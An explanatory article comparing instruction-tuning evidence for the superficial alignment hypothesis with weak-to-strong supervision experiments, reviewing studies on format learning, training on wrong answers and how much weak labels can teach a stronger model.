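# Do Weak Labels Work Like Instruction Demonstrations? Format Learning and Weak-to-Strong Supervision Compared

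## What are the two kinds of experiment, and why are they compared?

Instruction tuning and weak-to-strong training are two ways of finetuning a large language model, which means training it further after it has learned from a very large body of text. In instruction tuning, the model trains on example prompts paired with good responses. In weak-to-strong training, it trains on answers from a smaller, less capable model, and some of those answers are wrong. Surprisingly, about a thousand good responses can turn a raw language model into a usable assistant, and a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers often becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Researchers often explain both results by saying that the model already had the ability and finetuning only brought it out. That explanation comes from work on instruction tuning and may not fit weak-to-strong training as well.

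### Pretraining and finetuning

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network processes enormous quantities of text and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about grammar, facts, code and arithmetic, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both kinds of continuation.

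Finetuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In supervised finetuning, each example pairs an input with a target output, and training adjusts the network's internal weights to make the target more probable. The target can be a demonstration, which is a full response for the model to reproduce, or a label, which is a short answer such as "yes" or "no". Instruction tuning and weak-to-strong training both use this basic procedure, but with different targets.

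### A thousand demonstrations

By 2023, developers were training assistants on instruction datasets that could contain millions of examples, and often then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people rate highly. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked in *LIMA* how much of this was necessary. They finetuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta's LLaMA family on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, without reinforcement learning.

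The authors took 400 demonstrations from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts covered a wide range of subjects, while the responses kept to the style of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, for instance, the authors took only top answers with strong positive votes, and they filtered out answers that were in the first person or referred to other answers. The demonstrations were therefore both in the right form and, as far as votes and editing could ensure it, good answers.

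The test used 300 new prompts. Each model gave one response per prompt, and crowd workers compared two responses side by side and picked the better one or declared a tie. They rated LIMA's response as good as or better than that of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases, compared with 58% for Google's Bard and 65% for DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a model that the researchers had trained from the same LLaMA base on 52,000 examples.

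The 43% includes ties, so GPT-4 won outright in the other 57%. The crowd workers also gave only an overall preference, so we can't tell whether they chose a response for its layout or its correctness. When Zhou and colleagues graded 50 of LIMA's responses by hand, they rated half excellent and found that six did not meet the prompt's requirements. LIMA's results were still remarkable for a model fine-tuned on a thousand examples, though Zhou and colleagues warned that it was less robust than a commercial product.

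They read this result as strong support for what they named the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment, the training that comes afterwards, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". For example, a base model can continue text as a forum quarrel, a news report, an exam paper or a polite answer, and finetuning narrows that range to the polite answer. Format here means the kind, layout and style of an answer, and content means what the answer asserts, which can be right or wrong. On this hypothesis, the demonstrations teach format, since pretraining has already supplied nearly all the content.

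If the hypothesis is true, a rather small set of examples should be enough, and in the experiment it was. But this result does not by itself establish the hypothesis, because a large pretrained model might also learn new content quickly. A thousand examples could then teach some content as well as format.

The comparison is out of date, because Zhou and colleagues sampled the rival products in April 2023 and developers have long since replaced them, but the hypothesis is still in use. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) extends it to reasoning. It attributes the success of another finetuning run on 1,000 samples to reasoning ability that the model already had, with the samples teaching it only to write that reasoning out. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out that the original hypothesis doesn't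 precisely define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", so supporters and critics have tested rather different claims, with mixed results.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different concern, that humans may be unable to judge the behaviour of future models. People steer current models by rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad behaviour, which works as long as they can tell the two apart. But if a future model writes a million lines of intricate code, no human reviewer may be able to tell whether the code is safe or even does what the user asked. Humans would then be weak supervisors of a stronger system. Nobody can test that situation directly yet, so the researchers, who were at OpenAI, used a small model as the supervisor instead of a human.

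Their design has three steps.

1. **The weak supervisor.** The experimenters finetune a small pretrained model on correct labels for some task. They then run it on fresh examples and keep its answers, right and wrong alike. These answers are the weak labels.
2. **The student.** They finetune a larger pretrained model on the weak labels. In the basic version, naive finetuning, the student trains simply to match those labels, with no added loss and no filtering of doubtful examples.
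3. **The strong ceiling.** They finetune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score stands for what the larger model can do on the task when the supervision is faultless.

Distillation, a more familiar technique, trains a smaller student model to imitate a strong teacher's outputs closely. In weak-to-strong supervision, the supervisor is the weaker model. Perfect imitation would therefore be disappointing, since the student would be no better than its supervisor.

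To measure how far a student gets beyond that, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, writes it as a fraction:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 75% and the strong ceiling 90%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 50%. A PGR of zero means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 100% means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. PGR also depends on the ceiling, so if the ceiling were 80%, the same student would have a PGR of 75%.

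The original study used base models from the GPT-4 family as both students and supervisors, and their pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. It tested them on three kinds of task. The first was 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, converted to binary classification. The second was chess puzzles, where the model has to give the best next move. The third was reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. Results varied considerably with the kind of task and the size of the student.

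Researchers still use this design. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to invent better methods for training a strong student with a weak teacher, and scored the agents by PGR (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

### Elicitation or label learning

Burns and colleagues saw two possibilities for a strong student trained on a weaker supervisor's labels. The student might learn to imitate the supervisor, errors included, since training rewards that. Or it might do better than its labels, because a strong pretrained model should already have good internal representations of many tasks. The supervisor would then only have to "elicit what the strong model already knows". OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the public announcement of the work, describes the same two possibilities and calls the hopeful one eliciting "latent knowledge".

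This is very close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. In both accounts, pretraining supplies the competence and finetuning only indicates which part of it to use, so the two claims nearly coincide if "format" is replaced with "task". They differ in the problem they address, since LIMA had to explain how so few examples could be enough, while weak-to-strong training has to explain how examples with so many mistakes could be. The explanation for LIMA does seem to help with weak-to-strong training too. If the student only needs a pointer to the right task, faulty labels might still be enough, provided that they point to that task more clearly than to any other.

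EleutherAI suggests how this could happen. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rough heuristics than for the truth, because the heuristics also explain the mistakes. But the student may have a strong bias towards the true concept from pretraining, and limited finetuning may not overcome it.

The elicitation reading is that weak labels only point the student to a task it can already do. The label-learning reading is that the student also learns the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones.

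*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to teach a strong model to talk like a pirate using responses from a weaker model, Falcon 7B. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in a pirate voice but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. If only elicitation were at work, a student trained on such responses would adopt the voice and keep its own knowledge of films. Under label learning, it would also pick up some of the errors.

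Somerstep and colleagues expect the strong model to inherit its weak supervisor's errors. In their mathematical model, a student that only fits a biased supervisor's labels has an expected error at least as large as the supervisor's squared bias. They do not deny that the strong model has the relevant knowledge, but they argue that naive finetuning is a poor way to elicit it, and they propose a different procedure. So even if everyone agrees that the latent knowledge is there, that does not settle which reading is right. Settling it requires evidence that training on weak labels brings the knowledge out.

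Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue for elicitation and give a proof for a simplified case. Their student is a small neural network that must find one direction in a space with very many dimensions. Pretraining has already narrowed the search to a much smaller subspace that contains the direction, but has not identified it. The student then finds the direction by training on the weak model's outputs, and the number of examples it needs depends on the size of the subspace rather than the whole space. They call this elicitation, though the student does learn the direction during this training. Their guarantee also holds only up to a limit that depends partly on the weak model's error, so the supervisor's faults still have some effect.

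A student may well do some of both. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out a case where it does, for a student that fits its labels by a linear rule on fixed features. In the simplest version the student's error has two parts:

$$\text{student's error} = A + \lVert Pe \rVert^2$$

Here *e* is the supervisor's error, and *Pe* is the portion of it that the student's features can express. The student inherits that portion in full and filters out the rest. The term *A* is the error that would remain even with perfect labels, because the features cannot express the whole truth. In one example, the weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations that differ only in where their largest error lies. The student's error is 3 when that largest error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 when it lies inside. Large language models are not linear rules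 on fixed features, so the result shows only that the two readings can both be true.

PGR alone doesn't show how much of each is happening. Suppose, using the earlier figures, that the supervisor gets 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong and the student gets 25 wrong. The PGR is 50% regardless of which questions those are. If the supervisor also made all 25 of the student's mistakes, that looks like label learning, though it could also be that the same questions are hard for both models. If the supervisor made only 10 of them, which is about what chance would give if the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, that looks like elicitation.

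The LIMA result has little or none of this ambiguity. Its demonstrations were full responses that people had selected or written for their quality, so a model that reproduced them would have been a good assistant. A weak label can be a single word and can be wrong, and a student that only reproduces such labels does no better than its weak supervisor. The two kinds of experiment are compared here to find out which features of the instruction-tuning evidence are missing from weak-to-strong experiments, and whether their absence changes the conclusion.

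## What must examples contain to teach a format?

If finetuning mainly teaches a format, examples should stay useful even when their content is wrong or missing. Researchers can easily test this by deleting the explanation of a task, swapping right answers for wrong ones or scrambling the numbers in a calculation, then training a model on the result and measuring how much worse it does. They have run many such experiments since 2023, and most find that models learn a format from very few examples. The evidence is mixed on whether models also learn anything else.

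### Learning the permitted answers

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, studied an older kind of instruction tuning than LIMA's. They used over 800 English-language tasks, some with a fixed set of labels and some that call for free text. Each training input contained a task definition, one or two worked examples and a new item. They trained the model to produce the right output for the new item, then tested it on tasks that were not in the training set. The main model was a version of Google's T5 with 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

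Kung and Peng altered the definitions and the worked examples separately. The simplified definition for a classification task was only the list of permitted labels, and for a free-text task they left the definition out. Their misleading examples had inputs and outputs of the right kind, but each output was wrong for its input.

Models trained with simplified definitions scored about as well as models trained with full ones, whether they saw 10 items per task or 800. Misleading examples worked as well as correct ones up to about 50 items per task, and correct ones worked slightly better at 200.

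The reason may be that the model had mostly learned which answers it could give. Before training, only 27% of its answers to classification tasks were permitted labels. After training on a single item per task, 97% were, and its accuracy had risen from 12.78% to 43%. Kung and Peng compared this with a baseline that picks a permitted label at random, which scored 42.6%. So almost the whole gain from light training could come from learning the format. With 200 items per task the model reached 52%, and random guessing can't explain the extra nine points.

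However, the misleading examples appeared only in the prompt, and the model was still trained to produce correct outputs. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a task despite a bad example next to the question, not that it can learn the task from wrong answers. The models also did not ignore the examples completely, since misleading examples at test time lowered their scores.

Kung and Peng tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters and none trained with RLHF. One model they tested, Alpaca, clearly did use the definitions. Alpaca, an assistant finetuned on demonstrations from OpenAI's DaVinci003, lost almost ten points on free-text tasks when tested with simplified definitions.

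### Which words finetuning changes

Comparing a base model with its finetuned version token by token shows more directly what finetuning does. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the finetuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the finetuned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, and shifted if it ranked the token below third.

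Across 1,000 questions, an average of 77.7% of the tokens were unshifted, and 92.2% were among the base model's top three. In each of three pairs of models, only 5–7% of the tokens were shifted. These were mostly words like "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry", which open a reply politely, link its parts or introduce a warning. In an answer about a dog breed, nearly all the tokens in the name "Chihuahua" and the facts about its weight and length were unshifted. Shifts became rarer as an answer went on.

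Lin and colleagues take this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, and it does fit. But the base model was always given the finetuned model's answer up to that point, and even a base model will probably continue well once an answer has started with a sensible plan. The 77.7% therefore measures how well the base model continues the finetuned model's answers, and the base model might still answer badly on its own.

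Counting changed tokens also treats every token as equally important. In a long calculation, one wrong digit makes the answer wrong, but it counts the same as a "However". If finetuning changed 5% of the tokens, the change would look equally superficial whether or not it included the few tokens that decide if an answer is right.

### Abilities that keep improving

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that the evidence for the hypothesis came mainly from chat, where a change of style can improve the score a lot. They chose tasks where a program can check the answer, or at least compare it with a known one. These were maths, coding, instruction following and questions that require several facts in a row. They finetuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on between 100 and 10,000 examples, as far as each dataset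 allowed. Performance kept rising, roughly as a power of the number of examples:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here *P* is the score, *D* is the number of finetuning examples and *b* is a constant fitted for each model and task. If *b* were 10, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.26. The curve flattens but keeps rising, though in practice the score can't exceed 100%.

To see what was improving, the researchers collected wrong answers from Llama-3 models and had GPT-4o sort them by error type. The training examples split each problem into sub-questions, answered them in turn and put the final answer after a separator, which made format errors easy to spot. Format mostly stopped improving after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with 1,000 examples and fell again with the full training set.

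They also report that the total number of mistakes tracks reasoning errors more closely than format errors. For maths, *r*² (where 1 is a perfect fit) is 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for format errors, a gap too small to prove much. The gap is wider for the questions that require combining several facts, at 0.99 and 0.83.

They finetuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and the maths copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. The original LIMA study also relied on overall preferences.

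A supporter of the hypothesis can partly answer this by arguing that splitting a problem into sub-questions is also a format. A base model may know the arithmetic but not usually write out the steps. On that view, LIMA's demonstrations taught the wrong format for maths. The continued improvement after 100 examples is harder to explain this way, because by then the model was already laying out its answers correctly.

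Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model first turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, and then a final matrix turns those numbers into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze the whole base model and trained only an addition to that final matrix:

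$$\text{token scores} = (W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x)$$

In this formula, *f_b(x)* is what the frozen base model computes from the text *x*, *W_b* is its original final matrix, and *ΔW* is the trained addition to that matrix. *ΔW* was trained to match the finished chat model's full set of next-token probabilities. It can make "To find" a more likely opening than a heading mark, but it can't change how the model relates one part of a text to another. Chen and colleagues define superficial knowledge as what can be added in this way.

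With two sizes of Llama-2, the new matrix removed toxic and harmful responses as completely as full alignment did. It recovered only 58% of the gain on GSM8K on average, and 78% on a test of truthful answers. It matched the chat model almost perfectly for about the first ten tokens of a response and less well after that, which agrees with what Lin and colleagues saw.

One of their examples shows why a count of tokens can mislead. The problem is to find the total cost of three kinds of pastry. The base model with the new matrix set out the steps in the chat model's style and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. The base model's own top prediction for the first digit of the total was 8, so a single shifted token made the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

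This is evidence about alignment in general more than about small sets of demonstrations. Llama-2's chat models went through RLHF as well as finetuning, and may have learned things that no set of a thousand examples would teach.

### A reply that counts bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues think that both objections depend on what one takes "knowledge" and "superficial" to mean. They replace those words with a quantity called task complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task. The version that matters here gives the program a pretrained model to work with:

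$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

*T* is the task, *δ* is the target score and *θ* is the model's weights. *P* ranges over all possible programs, and *P_θ* is a program that can use the weights without counting them toward its length. Its length includes everything someone must add to the model to reach the target, such as a prompt, training examples or new weights, along with the code to use them. Standard software libraries don't count.

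This puts prompting and finetuning on the same scale. A three-example prompt and a script that finetunes the model on a thousand examples before it answers are both programs, each with a length in bits. The minimum length can't be computed, but any program that reaches the target score gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many programs of different kinds and kept the shortest for each score. They used the model itself to compress prompts and training examples, so text that the model predicts well takes up very little space.

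On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or 545 characters of uncompressed plain text) raised Olmo3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, to 72.2%. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Instruction following required larger programs, somewhat more than a megabyte for the best scores.

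In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, with a pretrained model, many tasks need only a short program where they would need a very long one from scratch. This gives Vergara-Browne and colleagues an answer to Raghavendra and colleagues. More examples can raise scores because a higher target may need more information, but a short program can still score fairly well. For Olmo3-32B, a program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4% on GSM8K. It scored about six points higher than the 4,358-bit program but was some 275 times as long.

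They reply to Chen and colleagues that training the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model. It produced longer and less accurate programs than the best alternatives. They also see no reason to count knowledge as already present only if a single matrix can extract it.

Both replies are fair, but the new definition changes what the hypothesis claims. The original claim was that finetuning teaches format and hardly any content. The new one is about how much information finetuning adds, whatever that information is. It might specify a layout, or it might contain a worked example with a useful method in it. It could also be a false fact, since a few words are enough to teach a model that John Wayne starred in a film he had nothing to do with. So a short program is good evidence that the model already had most of what the task needs, but it doesn't show that the program added only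 format.

The new hypothesis is also difficult to refute, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately don't fix how short a program must be or how high it must score. They see no principled place to draw the line. Getting the best performance from a pretrained model can also take a program too large to reasonably call superficial. On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 reached its best score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, or some 16 bits per model parameter.

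### Demonstrations with wrong answers

Researchers can test whether the form or the content of demonstrations matters by keeping the form and making the content wrong. Most experiments of this type use reasoning traces, demonstrations that work through a problem at length before giving the answer. Developers normally discard traces that end in a wrong answer.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, to make several damaged versions, and finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each. The wrong-answer version instead used an equal number of traces that had actually ended in a wrong answer. The table shows average scores on four maths benchmarks, with the share of the gain from correct traces that remained in the last column.

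| Training traces | Average score | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 56.7% | – |
| Correct | 66.3% | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | 67% |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0% | 66% |
| 70% of digits corrupted | 62.0% | 55% |
| All digits corrupted | 2.7% | none |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | none |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% | none |
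| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% | none |

The gain from training was a third smaller with wrong answers than with correct ones. The model scored 56.7% before this training, 63.1% after training on wrong answers, and 66.3% after training on correct ones. However, the benchmarks are small. Most of the difference between correct and wrong answers comes from AIME 2024, a competition exam with 30 problems, where it amounts to three problems.

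The model coped with 70% corruption of the digits but collapsed completely at 100%, probably because of how Li and colleagues corrupted them. They replaced digits with random ones from 0 to 9. With 70% of digits replaced, the right digit would still appear 37% of the time and each wrong one only 7% of the time, a difference the model could learn from thousands of traces. If every digit were replaced, all ten would be equally likely and the model could only learn to write random numbers. So the model tolerated errors that were scattered at random. Errors that mostly favored the same wrong answer, as a weaker model's might, wouldn't cancel out like that.

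Shuffling the steps wiped out the gain, even though each step was intact and about the right problem. The model copied the shuffled pattern, and over 92% of its responses began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its individual steps matters little. Structure here includes whether each step follows from the one before, not just layout or tone. If that counts as format, then format includes much of what people ordinarily call reasoning.

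They also trained the model on ordinary short solutions from a standard dataset, which were meant to be correct. Its scores fell on all four benchmarks, from 84.8% to 70.4% on one of them, even though training on long traces with wrong answers had helped it.

In a larger comparison, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-4B to write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, which gave 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Several Qwen and Llama models were then finetuned on one set or the other. Averaged over the maths tests, the wrong-answer traces produced 94.7% of the gain from the right-answer traces. On tests of general knowledge, science and coding, results from the two sets were within about a point of each other on average.

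They then tested the models on the training problems. A model that had learned the wrong answers should do badly on those problems. But Qwen3-4B-Base rose from about 13% to 34.6% after training on wrong solutions to them, compared with 36.4% after training on right ones. This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn from a demonstration without learning the claims in it. However, many problems must have come with several different wrong solutions, and if these gave different answers, the model had no single wrong answer to memorise.

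Adding wrong traces can even improve accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% on the maths tests when trained on only 512 correct traces, and 26.4% when trained on those plus five times as many wrong ones. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

### Where tolerance runs out

A trace can be mostly sound even if its final answer is wrong. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) checked this by reading some traces from Gemma-2-27B. Six of the ten with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of the ten with right answers were fundamentally flawed and had got there by luck. If other datasets are similar, "correct" and "wrong" traces differ in content much less than the names suggest.

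So they prompted Gemma-2-27B to write solutions that were wrong throughout, with made-up formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these in different proportions with traces that reached the right answer. They finetuned the much smaller Gemma-2-2B on each mixture and tested it on competition maths. It scored 23% with no flawed traces, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. Before finetuning it had scored 12%, so the model did learn something from thoroughly wrong content, and training on that content alone made it less accurate.

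How much correctness matters also depends on the task. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B scored slightly higher after training on wrong-answer traces (40%) than on right-answer ones (38%). Correct solutions written by people gave only 29%, perhaps because a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to hit a target exactly, the model scored 36% with right-answer traces and only 16% with wrong-answer ones. Two other models showed a similar gap. Before training, none of the three could solve these puzzles without examples in the prompt, so they had less existing skill to draw on, and correctness mattered more.

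*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that filtering for correct answers can throw away useful examples. A reasoning model trained to write shorter traces scored 50.0% and 53.3% on two competition exams when trained on all 1,000 traces, but 43.3% and 33.3% when trained on only the 421 with correct answers. This is weak evidence about correctness itself, because the correct-only set was less than half the size and the filter had removed many of the long traces on hard problems. Each exam also had only 30 problems, so the gaps amount to two problems and six.

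The clearest result in the other direction comes from a very small model, the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2-1B. For *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) wrote a program that put realistic errors into correct GSM8K solutions. It might change a number or swap multiplication for division, and it usually carried the mistake through to the final answer. They finetuned the model on 361 versions of the data. After training on only correct solutions, it solved 43.61% of the test problems in at least one of two attempts. This fell steadily as the share of corrupted solutions rose, to an average of 13.80% when every solution was corrupt.

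The most damaging version had correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. The model evidently learned from the wrong answers, even though the solutions were perfectly formatted and nearly everything in them was true.

Several things could explain why Misra and colleagues found much less tolerance for errors than Yu and colleagues did. Their model was smaller than any that Yu and colleagues used, and may have had less existing ability to draw on. They produced the errors with fixed rules, which made them more regular than a model's natural mistakes. GSM8K solutions are also only a few lines long, so one error spoils a larger share of the solution. The experiment used only one model and one dataset, so it can't separate these explanations.

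Misra and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to the original problems. Accuracy returned to about 60% regardless of how bad the finetuning data had been. In one version, they finetuned the model on just eight three-line traces with nonsense sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, this model reached 69.30%, compared with 60.71% for a model first finetuned on correct GSM8K solutions and 35.00% for one with no finetuning. They conclude that finetuning supplies the form and reinforcement learning finds the reasoning. That describes the final model well, but the finetuned model had also learned errors, and removing them took a second stage with correct rewards, which naive finetuning on weak labels lacks.

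### Three signatures of format learning

These experiments suggest three signs that a model has learned a format rather than content. Researchers can check for each sign in a weak-to-strong experiment too.

The most obvious sign that examples only show a model what kind of answer to give is that its score levels off early, once it gives that kind of answer reliably. Learning to do so took one item per task in Kung and Peng's classification tests and about 100 examples in the maths experiments of Raghavendra and colleagues. Checking for this sign requires scores at many training-set sizes, because a model that scores well after 1,000 examples might still be improving. The scores also have to measure correctness, since people or models that judge by overall preference may be rewarding style.

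Another sign is that the model keeps most of its gain when trained on wrong answers and doesn't repeat those answers when given the same problems again. The gain has to be measured against the model's performance before training. Otherwise, a model that learned nothing useful can look tolerant of wrong answers just because it was already good. The kind of error also matters, since scattered errors do far less harm than errors that are systematic or present throughout.

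The last sign is that prompting and finetuning give nearly the same result. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so if a few examples in a prompt do as well as finetuning, the model probably had the ability already. Lin and colleagues tested this with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, containing general instructions and three carefully styled examples. GPT models rated the responses from 1 to 5. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, and its official finetuned version averaged 4.44. For Llama-2-70B, the scores were 4.74 and 4.67. Llama-2-7B with the prompt scored slightly lower than its chat version.

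Lin and colleagues got that result on a test set they had built themselves. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried the same prompt on MT-Bench, an established benchmark of two-turn conversations, each with a question and a follow-up. Most official assistants scored well above the prompted models. Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 with the prompt, and its finetuned version scored 8.74. Some of the prompt's apparent success came from the settings used to pick each next token. With the same settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first question, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt.

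Official assistants have been trained on far more than three examples, so a fairer test gives prompting and finetuning the same data. Zhao and colleagues did this with between 3 and 4,000 examples. With high-quality data, the two methods did almost equally well on the first question. On the follow-up, finetuning was clearly better, and prompting did worse than the base model with no examples, partly because the examples had only one turn each. When they added a second turn to the original prompt's examples, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Prompting and finetuning are therefore roughly equivalent in situations like those in the examples, but less so in others.

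Wrong content in a prompt also does more damage than the finetuning results suggest. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 on first questions with no examples and 7.81 with six good ones. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each answer with one to a different question in the same category, which kept the style about right, the score dropped to 5.49. When they instead moved each of the six original answers to the next question, it fell to 2.13. Answering the wrong question is a worse error than a slip in a calculation. Still, a model can gain as much from good examples in a prompt as from finetuning on them and yet do worse when the examples are bad, so a result that shows one of the three signs may not show the others.

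## What does a weak label tell the student besides which task to do?

Examples that teach only a format are largely redundant. After the first few dozen of LIMA's thousand demonstrations, each new one mostly shows again that answers should be helpful, orderly and in a certain tone. A weak label, by contrast, answers one particular question, and the right answer to the next question may be the opposite.

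Many weak-to-strong datasets pair a question with a candidate answer, and the label is "yes" if the answer is correct. For example, the question might be which gas plants absorb in photosynthesis, with the candidate answer "carbon dioxide" and the label "yes". Nearly any pretrained model knows this fact, so the label can only help by showing what the task is, namely that "yes" means "this answer is correct" and not something else, such as "this is about biology". If the question is obscure and only the supervisor knows the answer, the label also teaches the student a new fact. If the supervisor is wrong, the label trains the student on a false claim.

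A set of weak labels conveys the task, some correct answers the student lacks, and the supervisor's mistakes. Only the task matters much on the elicitation reading, while all three matter on the label-learning reading.

The task isn't always easy to separate from the answers. In a dataset about ethics, knowing the task includes knowing where the people who labeled it drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable. A student that learns this from the labels has learned more than which of its existing abilities to use.

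### An illustration in bits

Counting bits gives a rough idea of how much information a set of labels can carry about each of these. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

A yes-or-no label holds at most one bit, so 13,000 labels hold at most 13,000 bits. (In one experiment, Burns and colleagues had weak supervisors label about that many science questions.) Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally common, the supervisor is right 70% of the time and its errors follow no pattern. Someone who knew all the correct answers could then reconstruct the labels from a list of which ones are wrong. For each label, the shortest such list needs an average of

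$$-0.3\log_2 0.3 - 0.7\log_2 0.7 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

or some 11,500 bits in total. The remaining 0.12 bits per label, about 1,500 bits in all, are the most that the labels could reveal about the correct answers to someone who knew none of them.

Specifying the task takes far less information, since picking one concept out of a million takes only 20 bits. With labels this unreliable, a few hundred would probably be enough to identify the concept, as long as the other concepts match the labels only about half the time. The thousands of labels after that would add almost nothing about the task, much as the later demonstrations in a style dataset add little about style.

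Most of the 13,000 bits describe mistakes, but the student won't necessarily learn them. If the mistakes have no pattern, the student can reproduce them only by memorising individual labels, which wouldn't help it predict the supervisor's answers to new questions. Suppose instead that the supervisor is wrong on exactly the longest 30% of questions. Its accuracy is still 70%, but a 55-character sentence, or 440 bits of plain text, can describe all its errors. A student could learn that rule from a fraction of the labels and then make the same mistakes on new questions. Mistakes that take few bits to describe are therefore more dangerous. When Burns and colleagues created labels with the same number of errors arranged differently, including random errors and errors on the longest questions, the students' results varied widely.

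Real supervisors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Their labels can also hold more than one bit each. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained students on the supervisor's probabilities, so a label of 0.55 or 0.99 also shows how sure the supervisor was. Even without the probabilities, the labels could hold 13,000 bits, or about 1.6 kilobytes, which is much more than it takes to name a task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a few kilobytes can be enough to adapt a pretrained model to a task.

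### Do supervisors pass on knowledge that the student lacks?

A small model can have information that a larger one lacks, perhaps because it was trained on different text. In weak-to-strong experiments, the small model has also been trained on correct labels that the larger model, the student, never sees. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether this information, which they call complementary knowledge, reaches the student.

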